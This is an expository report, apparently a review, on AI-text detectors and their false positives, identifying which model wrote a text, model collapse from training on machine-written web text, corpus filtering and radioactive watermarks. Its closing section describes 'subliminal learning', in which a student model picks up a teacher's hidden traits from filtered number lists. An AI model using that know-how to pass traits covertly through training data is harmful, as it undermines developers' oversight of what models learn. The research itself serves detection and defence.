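People who use these products can also raise the false-positive rate by interpreting the results more loosely. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university applications from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives. When the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as machine use and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold. Applicants also submit several essays. If the false-positive rate is 1% per essay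 and errors are independent, someone who writes four has nearly a 4% chance that the detector wrongly flags at least one.

### Writers who are wrongly accused

In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS ran Pangram on every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 papers without review, or 18.4% of the total, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. These figures imply that the track received nearly 800 other papers. If Pangram's false positive rate was as low as on the older abstracts, it probably flagged no paper written without AI help. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about eight.

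An author accused of using AI has little evidence to dispute. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied source. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's.

The best-known evidence of unfair errors concerns people writing in a second language. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reported that the detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as machine-written. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches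 to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives the average error rate on the TOEFL essays as 61%. Of those 91 essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags on TOEFL essays to predictable wording. People with a limited vocabulary use common words in common orders, a pattern that statistical detectors associate with machine text. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though a chatbot had now edited the text.

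Later work suggests the problem depends heavily on the detector. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that its product treated non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from a website for English learners and found it 99.67% accurate on both the originals and versions with corrected grammar. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays. That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the essays have been public since 2023, and Pangram itself warns that developers can train on published tests.

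Predictability doesn't always put non-native writers at a disadvantage. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays in Czech by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English result.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), the largest recent test, used 135,389 academic texts by non-native speakers, each paired with a professionally edited version. On texts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for four simple predictability measures. The RoBERTa detector flagged 93%. The researchers used the detectors' standard settings, so a badly chosen threshold may explain some of the extreme figures.

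The pairs let Park and colleagues hold author and content constant, though they had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison. Editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Paying for editing could therefore make an author more or less suspect, depending on which detector a journal uses. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts. The company has an interest in the subject, though the results don't consistently favour its service.

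### Working out which model wrote a text

Investigators sometimes want to know which model produced a text, and popular models write in recognisable ways. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They trained a classifier on most of the answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.3% among chat versions of four small open-weight models and 87.3% among their base versions.

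Word choice explains much of this. A new classifier trained on the answers with their words in random order still scored 88.9%. Another scored 91.4% on answers that a separate model had paraphrased, so the habits go beyond exact wording.

Attribution becomes harder when models are related. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) instead tests a text against the candidate models' own probabilities. On passages of 300 tokens, the method separated unrelated models well, but most of its errors were between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which belong to the same family.

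Training on another model's output can also make models harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Google's Gemma on the same dialogues from ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time, although both had started from the same weights. The style of a text may therefore point to the model that supplied the training examples. Someone examining Alpaca's output, for example, might well have taken it for OpenAI's.

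These classifiers also have to choose from a fixed list, so they misattribute text from any model that isn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left xAI's Grok out of the training set, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Open weights add thousands of fine-tuned and merged copies to the possible sources, many of them private. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) argues that a single passage is not enough to identify which model wrote it when the models can produce the same texts and differ only in how often they do.

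Recorded Future named two altered versions of Llama 3 as the models CopyCop likely used. Writing style alone probably would not have distinguished them, since both were built from the same model.

### How open weights help detection

Published weights also help researchers build detectors. Binoculars needs full probabilities for every token, and access to Falcon's weights made it possible to compute them. Attribution by probability needs them too, so investigators can apply it directly only to models they can run.

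Published weights also help people who build classifiers, because they can generate as many samples as they like. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all nine Meta and Alibaba models on their own machines. They used OpenAI's models through its API and left out Claude models because of Anthropic's requirements. A hosted provider can also retire an old version, while researchers who have a copy of published weights can produce new samples for years. Those samples are useful because, as Nakajima and Mizuno found, classifiers trained on recent models often miss text from older ones.

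The classifier trained on text from earlier Meta models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, and the one trained on Muse-Glimmer's own output caught 97.4%. Anyone with suitable hardware could have built the second classifier soon after Meta published the weights. But training on a model's output only helps with models that researchers can obtain, and a person who fine-tunes a copy in private has no reason to share it.

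## Whether machine text on the web degrades later models, 2023 to 2026

Detectors miss much of the text written by unfamiliar models, so a developer that gathers training text from the web will also gather machine text it cannot identify. In May 2023 a group led by Ilia Shumailov at Oxford and Zakhar Shumaylov at Cambridge warned in a paper that this could damage later models. *Nature* published a revised version in July 2024. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, as the revised version is titled, describes "model collapse", a decline over several generations in which each model learns from text that the previous one produced. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. By late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

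### How rare cases disappear

The main cause of degradation is that every training set is finite. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million sentences, one of which mentions a particular village. A model that learned every frequency perfectly would mention the village in one sentence per million on average. If it then writes a million sentences for the next model to learn from, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. The chance that the village has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. A bigger dataset protects this village, but the same odds apply to anything that appears only once in the bigger dataset.

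Shumailov and colleagues name two further sources of error. A model may be too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to measurements with two peaks. The training procedure may also introduce errors. Each model learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds new ones.

The researchers also proved that collapse happens with a bell curve, or Gaussian, which has only two numbers to estimate: the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the sentences in human writing average 20 words, with a standard deviation of 5. The first "model" estimates both numbers from five human sentences. The second estimates them from five sentences that the first one generates, and so on. One possible run goes like this:

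| Model | Lengths of the five sentences it learns from | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17, 22, 26, 15, 21 | 20.2 | 4.3 |
| Second | 24, 19, 22, 25, 17 | 21.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 21, 26, 22, 20, 24 | 22.6 | 2.4 |

In the human text, about one sentence in 44 has more than 30 words, and about as many have fewer than 10. In the third model's output, about one sentence in 1,000 has more than 30 words, and fewer than one in ten million have under 10. The spread of sentence lengths has halved, and the mean has risen.

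The standard deviation can also rise in a given round, if the sample is more spread out than its source. Averaged over many runs, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) does not change, because a few runs in which it grows a lot offset the many in which it shrinks. But in any single run, it will eventually fall to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters, since nobody can afford to train many series of large language models and average the results.

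The decline is slower with larger samples. The standard deviation typically halves in about five rounds when each round has five sentences, and in about 137 rounds when each has 100.

### The experiment with OPT-125m

For their test on language models, Shumailov and colleagues downloaded OPT-125m, a small open-weight model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

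The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on held-out real articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m started at 115, and fine-tuning on real articles brought it down to 34. Models that learned only from their predecessor's output scored 20 to 28 points worse.

In a second version, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into every round, and the models degraded only slightly. They also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

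Given one prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about church architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models mostly wrote text that the first model would have been likely to write, along with a small amount that it would almost never have written.

The way the researchers generated the text probably made the decline worse. They used beam search, which keeps the five most promising continuations at each step and then picks the most likely one, whereas chatbots usually sample at random. Choosing the most likely wording removes some variety before training begins. The researchers penalised repeated phrases to test whether repetitive output caused the decline, but this roughly doubled the perplexity.

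### Early collectors and the call for coordination

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that there is a "first mover advantage" in training language models. A company that collected web text before chatbots became popular has data that contains little machine writing. The advantage is limited for old web pages, because anyone can get many of them from Common Crawl. But an archive from 2021 contains nothing about later events, so every developer still needs new text.

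The researchers also expected records of real conversations between people and models to become more valuable, which would favour hosted providers over developers that only publish weights.

Shumailov and colleagues suggested "community-wide coordination" to keep human text identifiable, in which everyone who creates or deploys language models would share the information needed to establish where a text came from. Their own experiment shows how difficult this would be, because they ran Meta's OPT-125m themselves. Meta had no record of the passage about jackrabbits and could not have confirmed that its model generated it.

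Hosted providers could pool their logs, but the pooled logs would not cover CopyCop's servers or any other private copy of an open-weight model. Each new developer of open-weight models adds more users who would have to take part, and nobody can list them.

### Adding machine text to human text

In the first OPT-125m experiment, each generation's output replaced the previous generation's training text. The web differs because old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, where each model trains on the original human data plus everything earlier models produced.

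They worked out the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model's expected squared error is:

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Here σ² is the amount of noise, d the number of input variables and T the number of examples. Each later model adds T examples of its own, with fresh noise. If every round replaces the data, the error of the nth model is n times E, so it grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error is E multiplied by:

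1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fitted line only 1/i as far as it would alone, and squaring the error turns 1/i into 1/i².

Accumulating also gives later models more data, which might have explained the result. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe, who had developed the linear model, suggested a third case to the researchers, in which the dataset grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The error then grows slowly but still without limit.

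| Model number | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

By the tenth round of accumulation, only a tenth of the data is human, but the error is just 55% higher than at the start. This calculation is pessimistic in assuming that people write nothing new after the first round.

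Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained from scratch in each round on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data each round, the average surprise per token on test stories for a GPT-2-type model with nine million weights rose from 1.82 for the first model to 2.39 for the fourth and 2.91 for the tenth. When they accumulated the data instead, the fourth model scored 1.74, slightly better than the first. When the set grew but was entirely synthetic, the fourth scored 2.18.

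Sampling settings made a large difference. At a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, the surprise under replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth model. With accumulation, it was still 1.75 at the fourth model.

These tests have two weaknesses. OpenAI's models had written the "original" stories, so the experiment contained no human text. The results reported for accumulation stop at about the fifth language model, so only the mathematics supports the claim about the long run.

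In a test on pictures of faces, the image models' error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old. The models continued to generate men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories, so rare details can disappear even when average error stays under control.

### Whether more data still helps

Developers expect a model to improve as they train it on more text. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, had already described collapse as the weakening of this relationship. That October, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave a formula for it, again for linear regression. When there are many more examples than input variables, the error on real data is roughly:

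error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

n is the total number of examples, p is the share that are synthetic, and c² measures how far the pattern in the synthetic data differs from the pattern in real data. More data reduces the first term towards zero but has no effect on the second, so the error eventually stops falling even if only 1% of the data is synthetic.

The 1% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the formula squares the synthetic share. If σ² and c² are both 1, the error cannot fall below 0.01 when 10% of the data is synthetic, or below 0.0001 when 1% is. At 1%, a developer would need about 10,000 examples per input variable before this minimum mattered as much as ordinary noise. The result is more worrying for a developer whose training set is a quarter or half machine text.

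Dohmatob and colleagues also asked whether a developer could solve the problem by giving synthetic examples less weight. They found that the best weight for synthetic data approaches zero as the dataset grows, so the developer should discard it, which requires knowing which examples are synthetic.

Poor synthetic data often degraded larger models more than smaller ones, although the theory predicts that this can reverse when a model is very large relative to its dataset.

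The researchers tested the idea on language models by training GPT-2-type models on mixtures of two sets of children's stories, an original set written by the open-weight model Mixtral and a synthetic set written by a small GPT-2. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expected progress to stop eventually, but the experiment showed only a slowdown.

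The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about the quality of synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed while the dataset grows. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' calculation, the first model also learns from a larger sample when T increases, so its output gets closer to the truth and later models inherit smaller errors. Each assumption fits some of the text on the web. New models write better than old ones, but pages written by older models stay online, and people can keep running a downloaded model for years after its developer has replaced it.

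### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 publications and finds eight definitions in use. It groups them into three broad families: the average error rises, the output becomes distorted or less varied, or extra data helps less than it should.

Different definitions of collapse can lead to opposite verdicts on the same experiment. In one study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The study's researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

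Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the OPT-125m experiment. In its 2023 version, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. By their reading, this counted as collapse only because later models had begun to write things that the first model never would, not because error kept growing or rare text vanished.

They also object that many predictions leave out how long collapse would take. In the simplest mathematical model, where each round draws a fixed number of items from the previous round's output, the number of rounds until only one distinct item remains is proportional to the dataset's size. There may be about a quadrillion tokens of public text, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is a good answer to predictions that future models will be useless, but a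 weaker one to concerns about losing rare facts, because the village in the earlier example has an 84% chance of vanishing in ten rounds even if the dataset is enormous.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept this distinction. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error if developers keep their human data and keep improving its quality. But they do expect models to lose some rare material, and say nobody knows how much or how quickly. Such losses may hurt minority groups most. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent.

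Most experiments also simplify how text gets from one model to the next. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) points out that earlier researchers either used only synthetic text or knew which samples were synthetic, while a developer collecting web pages usually doesn't know. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that on the web, people and institutions also select which machine text to keep. An editor may reject a nonsensical article before any developer can collect it. But selection could also favour bland, familiar text, and many spam sites have no editor.

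### Text from several models

Most early experiments trained a model on its own output or that of its direct predecessor. The web contains text from many models, and a fact that one model has lost may remain in another. Researchers have begun to test whether this variety makes machine text less harmful to later models.

In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, one on science questions, one on school mathematics and one on a second set of science questions. In each of 15 rounds, they pooled new text from all three models and used it to train each model again. Synthetic text made up none, half or all of the training data.

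When half of the data was synthetic, the models learned from one another. In one comparison, a model's loss (its average error per token) on a subject in which another model had specialised fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the specialist. The models had not been trained on each other's original data, so the synthetic text must have passed on some of the knowledge. But their performance also became more alike. The mathematical analysis by Vu and colleagues similarly predicts that small to moderate amounts of text from other models can help, but that the error rises as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

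Hodel and West (2025) ran a larger test in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, varying the number of models directly. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m and fine-tuned each copy on its share. In every later round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output, divided it equally again and retrained the models on it. They repeated the experiment with the smallest GPT-2 model.

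A single model did best at first because it trained on all the data. It lost this lead after three rounds with OPT and two with GPT-2, and its perplexity then rose quickly. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. Groups of 16 started badly but improved. With a version of OPT almost three times as large, the single model collapsed more severely, and groups of 16 did best.

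Hodel and West also replaced 10% of the synthetic text with real text in each round. This helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but larger groups still became the better choice as the rounds went on.

The design makes the effect of variety hard to isolate. Each model in a group of 16 trains on only a sixteenth of the data, and once the text is poor, learning from less of it does less damage. Hodel and West ran further tests and concluded that the amount of data could not fully explain the result. They also used beam search to generate the text, as Shumailov and colleagues had. When they added real randomness at an ordinary setting, the single model improved slightly and the larger groups got slightly worse.

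Two of Hodel and West's additional tests are more relevant to the web. Pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model consistently worked better than pairing two models from the same family. Adding more models similar to the existing ones did not prevent collapse, but adding models trained on previously unused text helped. Text from several models therefore seems less harmful than text from one, as long as the models have learned different things. All of these experiments used models with at most a few hundred million weights, and Hodel and West consider a test at the scale of commercial systems infeasible.

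Whether a model collapses also depends on where its data comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In this theory, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its supplier draws only on stable sources. It collapses if any chain of suppliers leads back to a model with no stable source. A developer that collects anonymous web text cannot trace these chains, particularly when they pass through private copies of open-weight models.

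Commercial models may also differ less than their number suggests. Vu and colleagues found that the known training sources of prominent models overlap heavily, with several developers using Common Crawl, Wikipedia and collections of books. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites research on an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. Some developers make their models even more similar by training on a competitor's output, as Alpaca's developers did.

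Open weights could increase variety or reduce it. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model on material the large companies have overlooked, such as local records or a less common language. The models in Hodel and West's main experiment all started from the same weights and became useful to one another through differences in their training text. But many of the altered models in circulation are only quantised or repackaged copies, so their output adds machine text to the web without adding any knowledge the original model lacked.

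## What one firm can do about its own training data, 2024 to 2026

A developer can choose which web pages to train on, though it cannot stop people from publishing machine-written ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by a language model in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate covers old pages as well as new ones, which helps explain why it is well below Graphite's figure of about half for newly published English articles.

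### Older text and licensed text

The easiest way to avoid machine text is to use only Common Crawl pages collected before 2022, because language models had written very little of the web by then. But the developer then misses later events and loses text that seems useful. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* reports training two models, each with 1.8 billion weights, on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The models trained on the last few snapshots, collected after ChatGPT's release, did well on standard tests.

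A developer can also be stricter with some websites than with others. *The uneven rise* found machine text on 29.5% of .com pages in August 2026, but on about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. Machine text was also less common on the most widely linked sites (11.6%) than on the least linked (27.5%). But sites in the two least-linked groups hold about 70% of all pages. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Dropping such sites would remove many of the rare local facts that models tend to lose first.

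Licensed and openly available collections are another source. *It's All Training* (2026) cites one of the largest, the Common Pile, which holds eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 2 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset. A developer can buy more text from publishers, but a licence doesn't prove that a person wrote it. *The uneven rise* cites an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers.

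### Removing a firm's own output

A company that watermarks or logs its model's text can search for that text in the pages it collects. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2011 watermark that Google presumably used to keep Google Translate's output out of its later training data.

Searching a log takes a lot of computation because the company has to compare every page it collects with everything its model has generated. Checking for a watermark takes less, but it misses some short, predictable or reworded text.

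Suppose a company collects 1,000,000 pages, and language models wrote 300,000 of them. The company's own model wrote 40% of the machine-written pages, or 120,000, and its watermark detector catches 80% of those. The company removes these 96,000 pages, which leaves 204,000 machine-written pages out of 904,000. The machine-written share falls only from 30% to about 23%.

The table also covers three other cases. In one, half of the text from the company's model comes from downloaded copies that add no watermark. In the last, other hosted providers wrote another 120,000 pages, open-weight models wrote the remaining 60,000, and all the hosted providers share their detectors.

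| What the company removes | Pages removed | Machine pages left | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 300,000 | 30.0% |
| 80% of its own marked text, when half its text is unmarked | 48,000 | 252,000 | 26.5% |
| 80% of its own text | 96,000 | 204,000 | 22.6% |
| All of its own text | 120,000 | 180,000 | 20.5% |
| 80% of all hosted providers' text | 192,000 | 108,000 | 13.4% |

The example ignores false positives and assumes each page is written entirely by people or entirely by machines. The 40% share is also a guess, and a high one for most developers. If the company's model had written only 5% of the machine pages, the same detector would lower the machine share from 30% to about 29%. A small developer therefore has little reason to build such a detector for this purpose.

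The benefit may still be greater than it looks from the percentages. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula for model collapse, the lasting error grows with the square of the machine-written share of the training data. Reducing that share from 30% to 23% would therefore cut the error by more than 40%, as long as the remaining machine text is no worse than what the company removed. Hodel and West's experiments also suggest that a model's own output harms it more than text from models that have learned different things.

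### Running a general detector

A general detector can catch text from other companies' models and from private copies of open-weight ones. The main drawback is that filtering with it also removes human writing. *The uneven rise* used an open-weight version of Pangram, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a standard test set. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

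In tests, the same detector caught 72% of fully machine-written English texts. If the million pages in the example were all in English and the detector did equally well on them, it would remove 216,000 machine pages and 31,500 human ones. Machine pages would then make up about 11% of the remaining pages, a smaller share than if the company had perfectly removed its own text. But the test texts came largely from models of around 2023, and detectors can miss much more of a new model's output.

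The results would be much worse in other languages. The detector caught only 36% of machine texts in a non-English test set, so a developer that filtered with it would let most machine text in other languages through. At the 28.5% rate, it would also discard nearly 200,000 of 700,000 pages written by bilingual people.

Speed and price also limit how much text a developer can check. The open-weight detector processed about 30 pages a second, and an average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to use. One copy of the detector would take around 20 months to check them, so a developer would have to run hundreds at once. The commercial Pangram 4 made fewer errors, but Pangram charges by the word, so the researchers ran it on only a small sample of their web pages.

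### Quality filters, and FineWeb's check for chatbot text

Many corpus builders instead select pages by quality, regardless of who wrote them. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how Hugging Face built its 15-trillion-token dataset from Common Crawl. They extracted the main text from each page, removed adult sites and non-English pages, and deleted near-duplicates. They then filtered out junk with simple rules, such as dropping pages where too few lines end in punctuation.

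Removing more text did not always help. When the researchers removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, they lost up to 90% of the oldest ones. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% that remained was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They got better results by removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

To build a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 score 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores. It ran the classifier on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. This took 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors and removed 92% of the dataset. Models trained on the remainder did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that developers who discard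 90% of their data may not have enough left for a long training run such as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens.

Hugging Face also wondered whether chatbot text explained why the latest snapshots had done so well. It had no reliable way to identify such text, so it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model". Their combined frequency stayed roughly constant until the snapshot from early spring 2023 and then rose steeply. People use these phrases too, and much chatbot text contains none of them, but people's writing habits alone would probably not have changed so fast.

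Models trained on the newer snapshots still did well, so Hugging Face concluded that the machine text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped. It cautioned that this might not hold for much larger training runs. Each test model was trained on only 27 billion tokens, and the web contained far less machine text then. *The uneven rise* puts the share of .com pages with machine text at 7% in early 2024, about a quarter of the share in August 2026. The result is therefore weak evidence that machine text would not harm a large model trained on recent pages.

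### Text that models write for other models

Developers also add machine-generated text to their training data on purpose. Hugging Face used the open-weight model Mixtral to write Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style articles and stories. *Recycling the Web* (2025) notes that the topics came partly from curated sources such as Khan Academy and partly from web pages. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA had language models rephrase web text to make the Nemotron-CC dataset larger without lowering its quality. Open-weight models suit this work because a developer can run them on its own machines without paying for each page. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used models such as Llama 3.2 to rewrite web text, and one setup produced 10.5 million documents.

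Other developers then train on the published collections. The Korean company SKT trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), most of its English web text came from a later version of Nemotron-CC, and SKT generated new synthetic data with its own models and stronger open-weight ones. SKT did not reprocess the public datasets it used. A company that uses public datasets this way could remove every page its own model wrote and still train on text from several other models. If the publisher labels its synthetic files, later developers can leave them out, but the label is lost once someone copies the text into an unmarked collection or onto a website.

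Distillation passes on one model's abilities more directly. A developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers, as the Stanford group did for Alpaca. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1 and published their weights. Other people can use these students as teachers, and after a few rounds it may be hard to say whose output a model learned from.

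Llama 3's licence kept Llama 2's ban on using the output to improve language models outside the Llama family. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Anyone may now train another model on the output, but if they distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". The names give a rough public record of which models were trained using Llama. The rule does not require anyone to label the text itself, and violations are as hard to detect as violations of BLOOM's disclosure clause.

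### Watermarks that leave a trace in other models

A watermark can sometimes reveal that a model learned from marked text. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues called watermarks with this property "radioactive". Under a given key, Aaronson's scheme favours the same next tokens after the same few tokens, so a student model trained on enough marked text learns to rate those choices slightly higher, even without the key or special sampling software. Anyone with the key can then check whether the student's predictions match the favoured tokens more often than chance would explain.

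Meta's researchers tested this with *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a new watermark that uses a version of Aaronson's scheme with two keys. With a single key, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so TextSeal switches between the keys at random. The detector computes scores under both keys and gives more weight to places where several words were plausible.

For the test, a 14-billion-weight model that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 wrote watermarked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The student was a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. The researchers discarded wrong or repetitive solutions and problems that the student could already solve, then fine-tuned it on the 2,000 or so solutions that remained. To look for the watermark, they gave the student the beginning of each solution and used the key to score its most likely next token. They repeated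 this at every position but counted identical cases only once.

TextSeal, SynthID-Text and Aaronson's original scheme all left a clear trace. For TextSeal, the probability of such a strong match by chance was about 2 in 10⁸⁴, even without the extra weighting. Training on watermarked solutions still raised the students' scores on a set of school mathematics problems from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, similar to the scores of a student trained on unmarked solutions.

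These conditions were favourable because all the training solutions carried the watermark and the researchers had copies of them. The researchers could also read the student's predictions at every position, which outsiders can do with an open-weight model but often not with a hosted one. In a web collection, one company's marked pages would be mixed with much other text. Before paying for a full training run, a company could still run the test on a small trial model of its own to check whether marked text had got past its filters.

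A model trained on watermarked text may also reproduce a weaker version of the watermark. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with a green-list watermark that scored around 20. The trained models' output scored around 6, still above the detection threshold of 4. This could help a company remove text written by models that were trained on its output. But it also means a positive result no longer proves that the company's service wrote the text.

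TextSeal can also find marked passages inside longer documents, which matters because many web pages mix human and machine writing. Sander and colleagues placed a marked passage of 400 tokens in unmarked Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document stopped working beyond about 4,000 tokens, but searching for marked stretches still found the passage in a 12,000-token document. A developer could delete such a passage and keep the rest of the page. The search failed when the researchers split the 400 tokens into five pieces across an 8,000-token document.

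TextSeal's detector caught 63.3% of short answers in five languages, averaging about 150 tokens, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 80% in the worked example may therefore be too high for short texts.

Publishers could use radioactive watermarks to find out whether a developer has trained on their books. Fernandez and colleagues had open-weight models reword texts while adding a watermark. This worked well on books and Wikipedia articles but less well on code, because rewording code can break it. A developer that licensed the marked version of a book to get human prose would instead be training on a language model's paraphrase.

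### Traits that survive filtering

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

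Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is probably because two copies of the same base model represent information in the same way, so adjusting the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers can also shift its other answers towards the teacher's. Filtering the text for unwanted content cannot prevent this, because the numbers contain nothing objectionable, so a developer would have to know which model wrote them.

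Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which saves computing power by leaving the original weights alone and training a much smaller set of numbers that the software adds to them. The effect weakened when that set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. Afterwards it named them up to 50.4% of the time when the test prompt began with the same standard introduction as the training examples, but at most 13.1% of the time with no introduction. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

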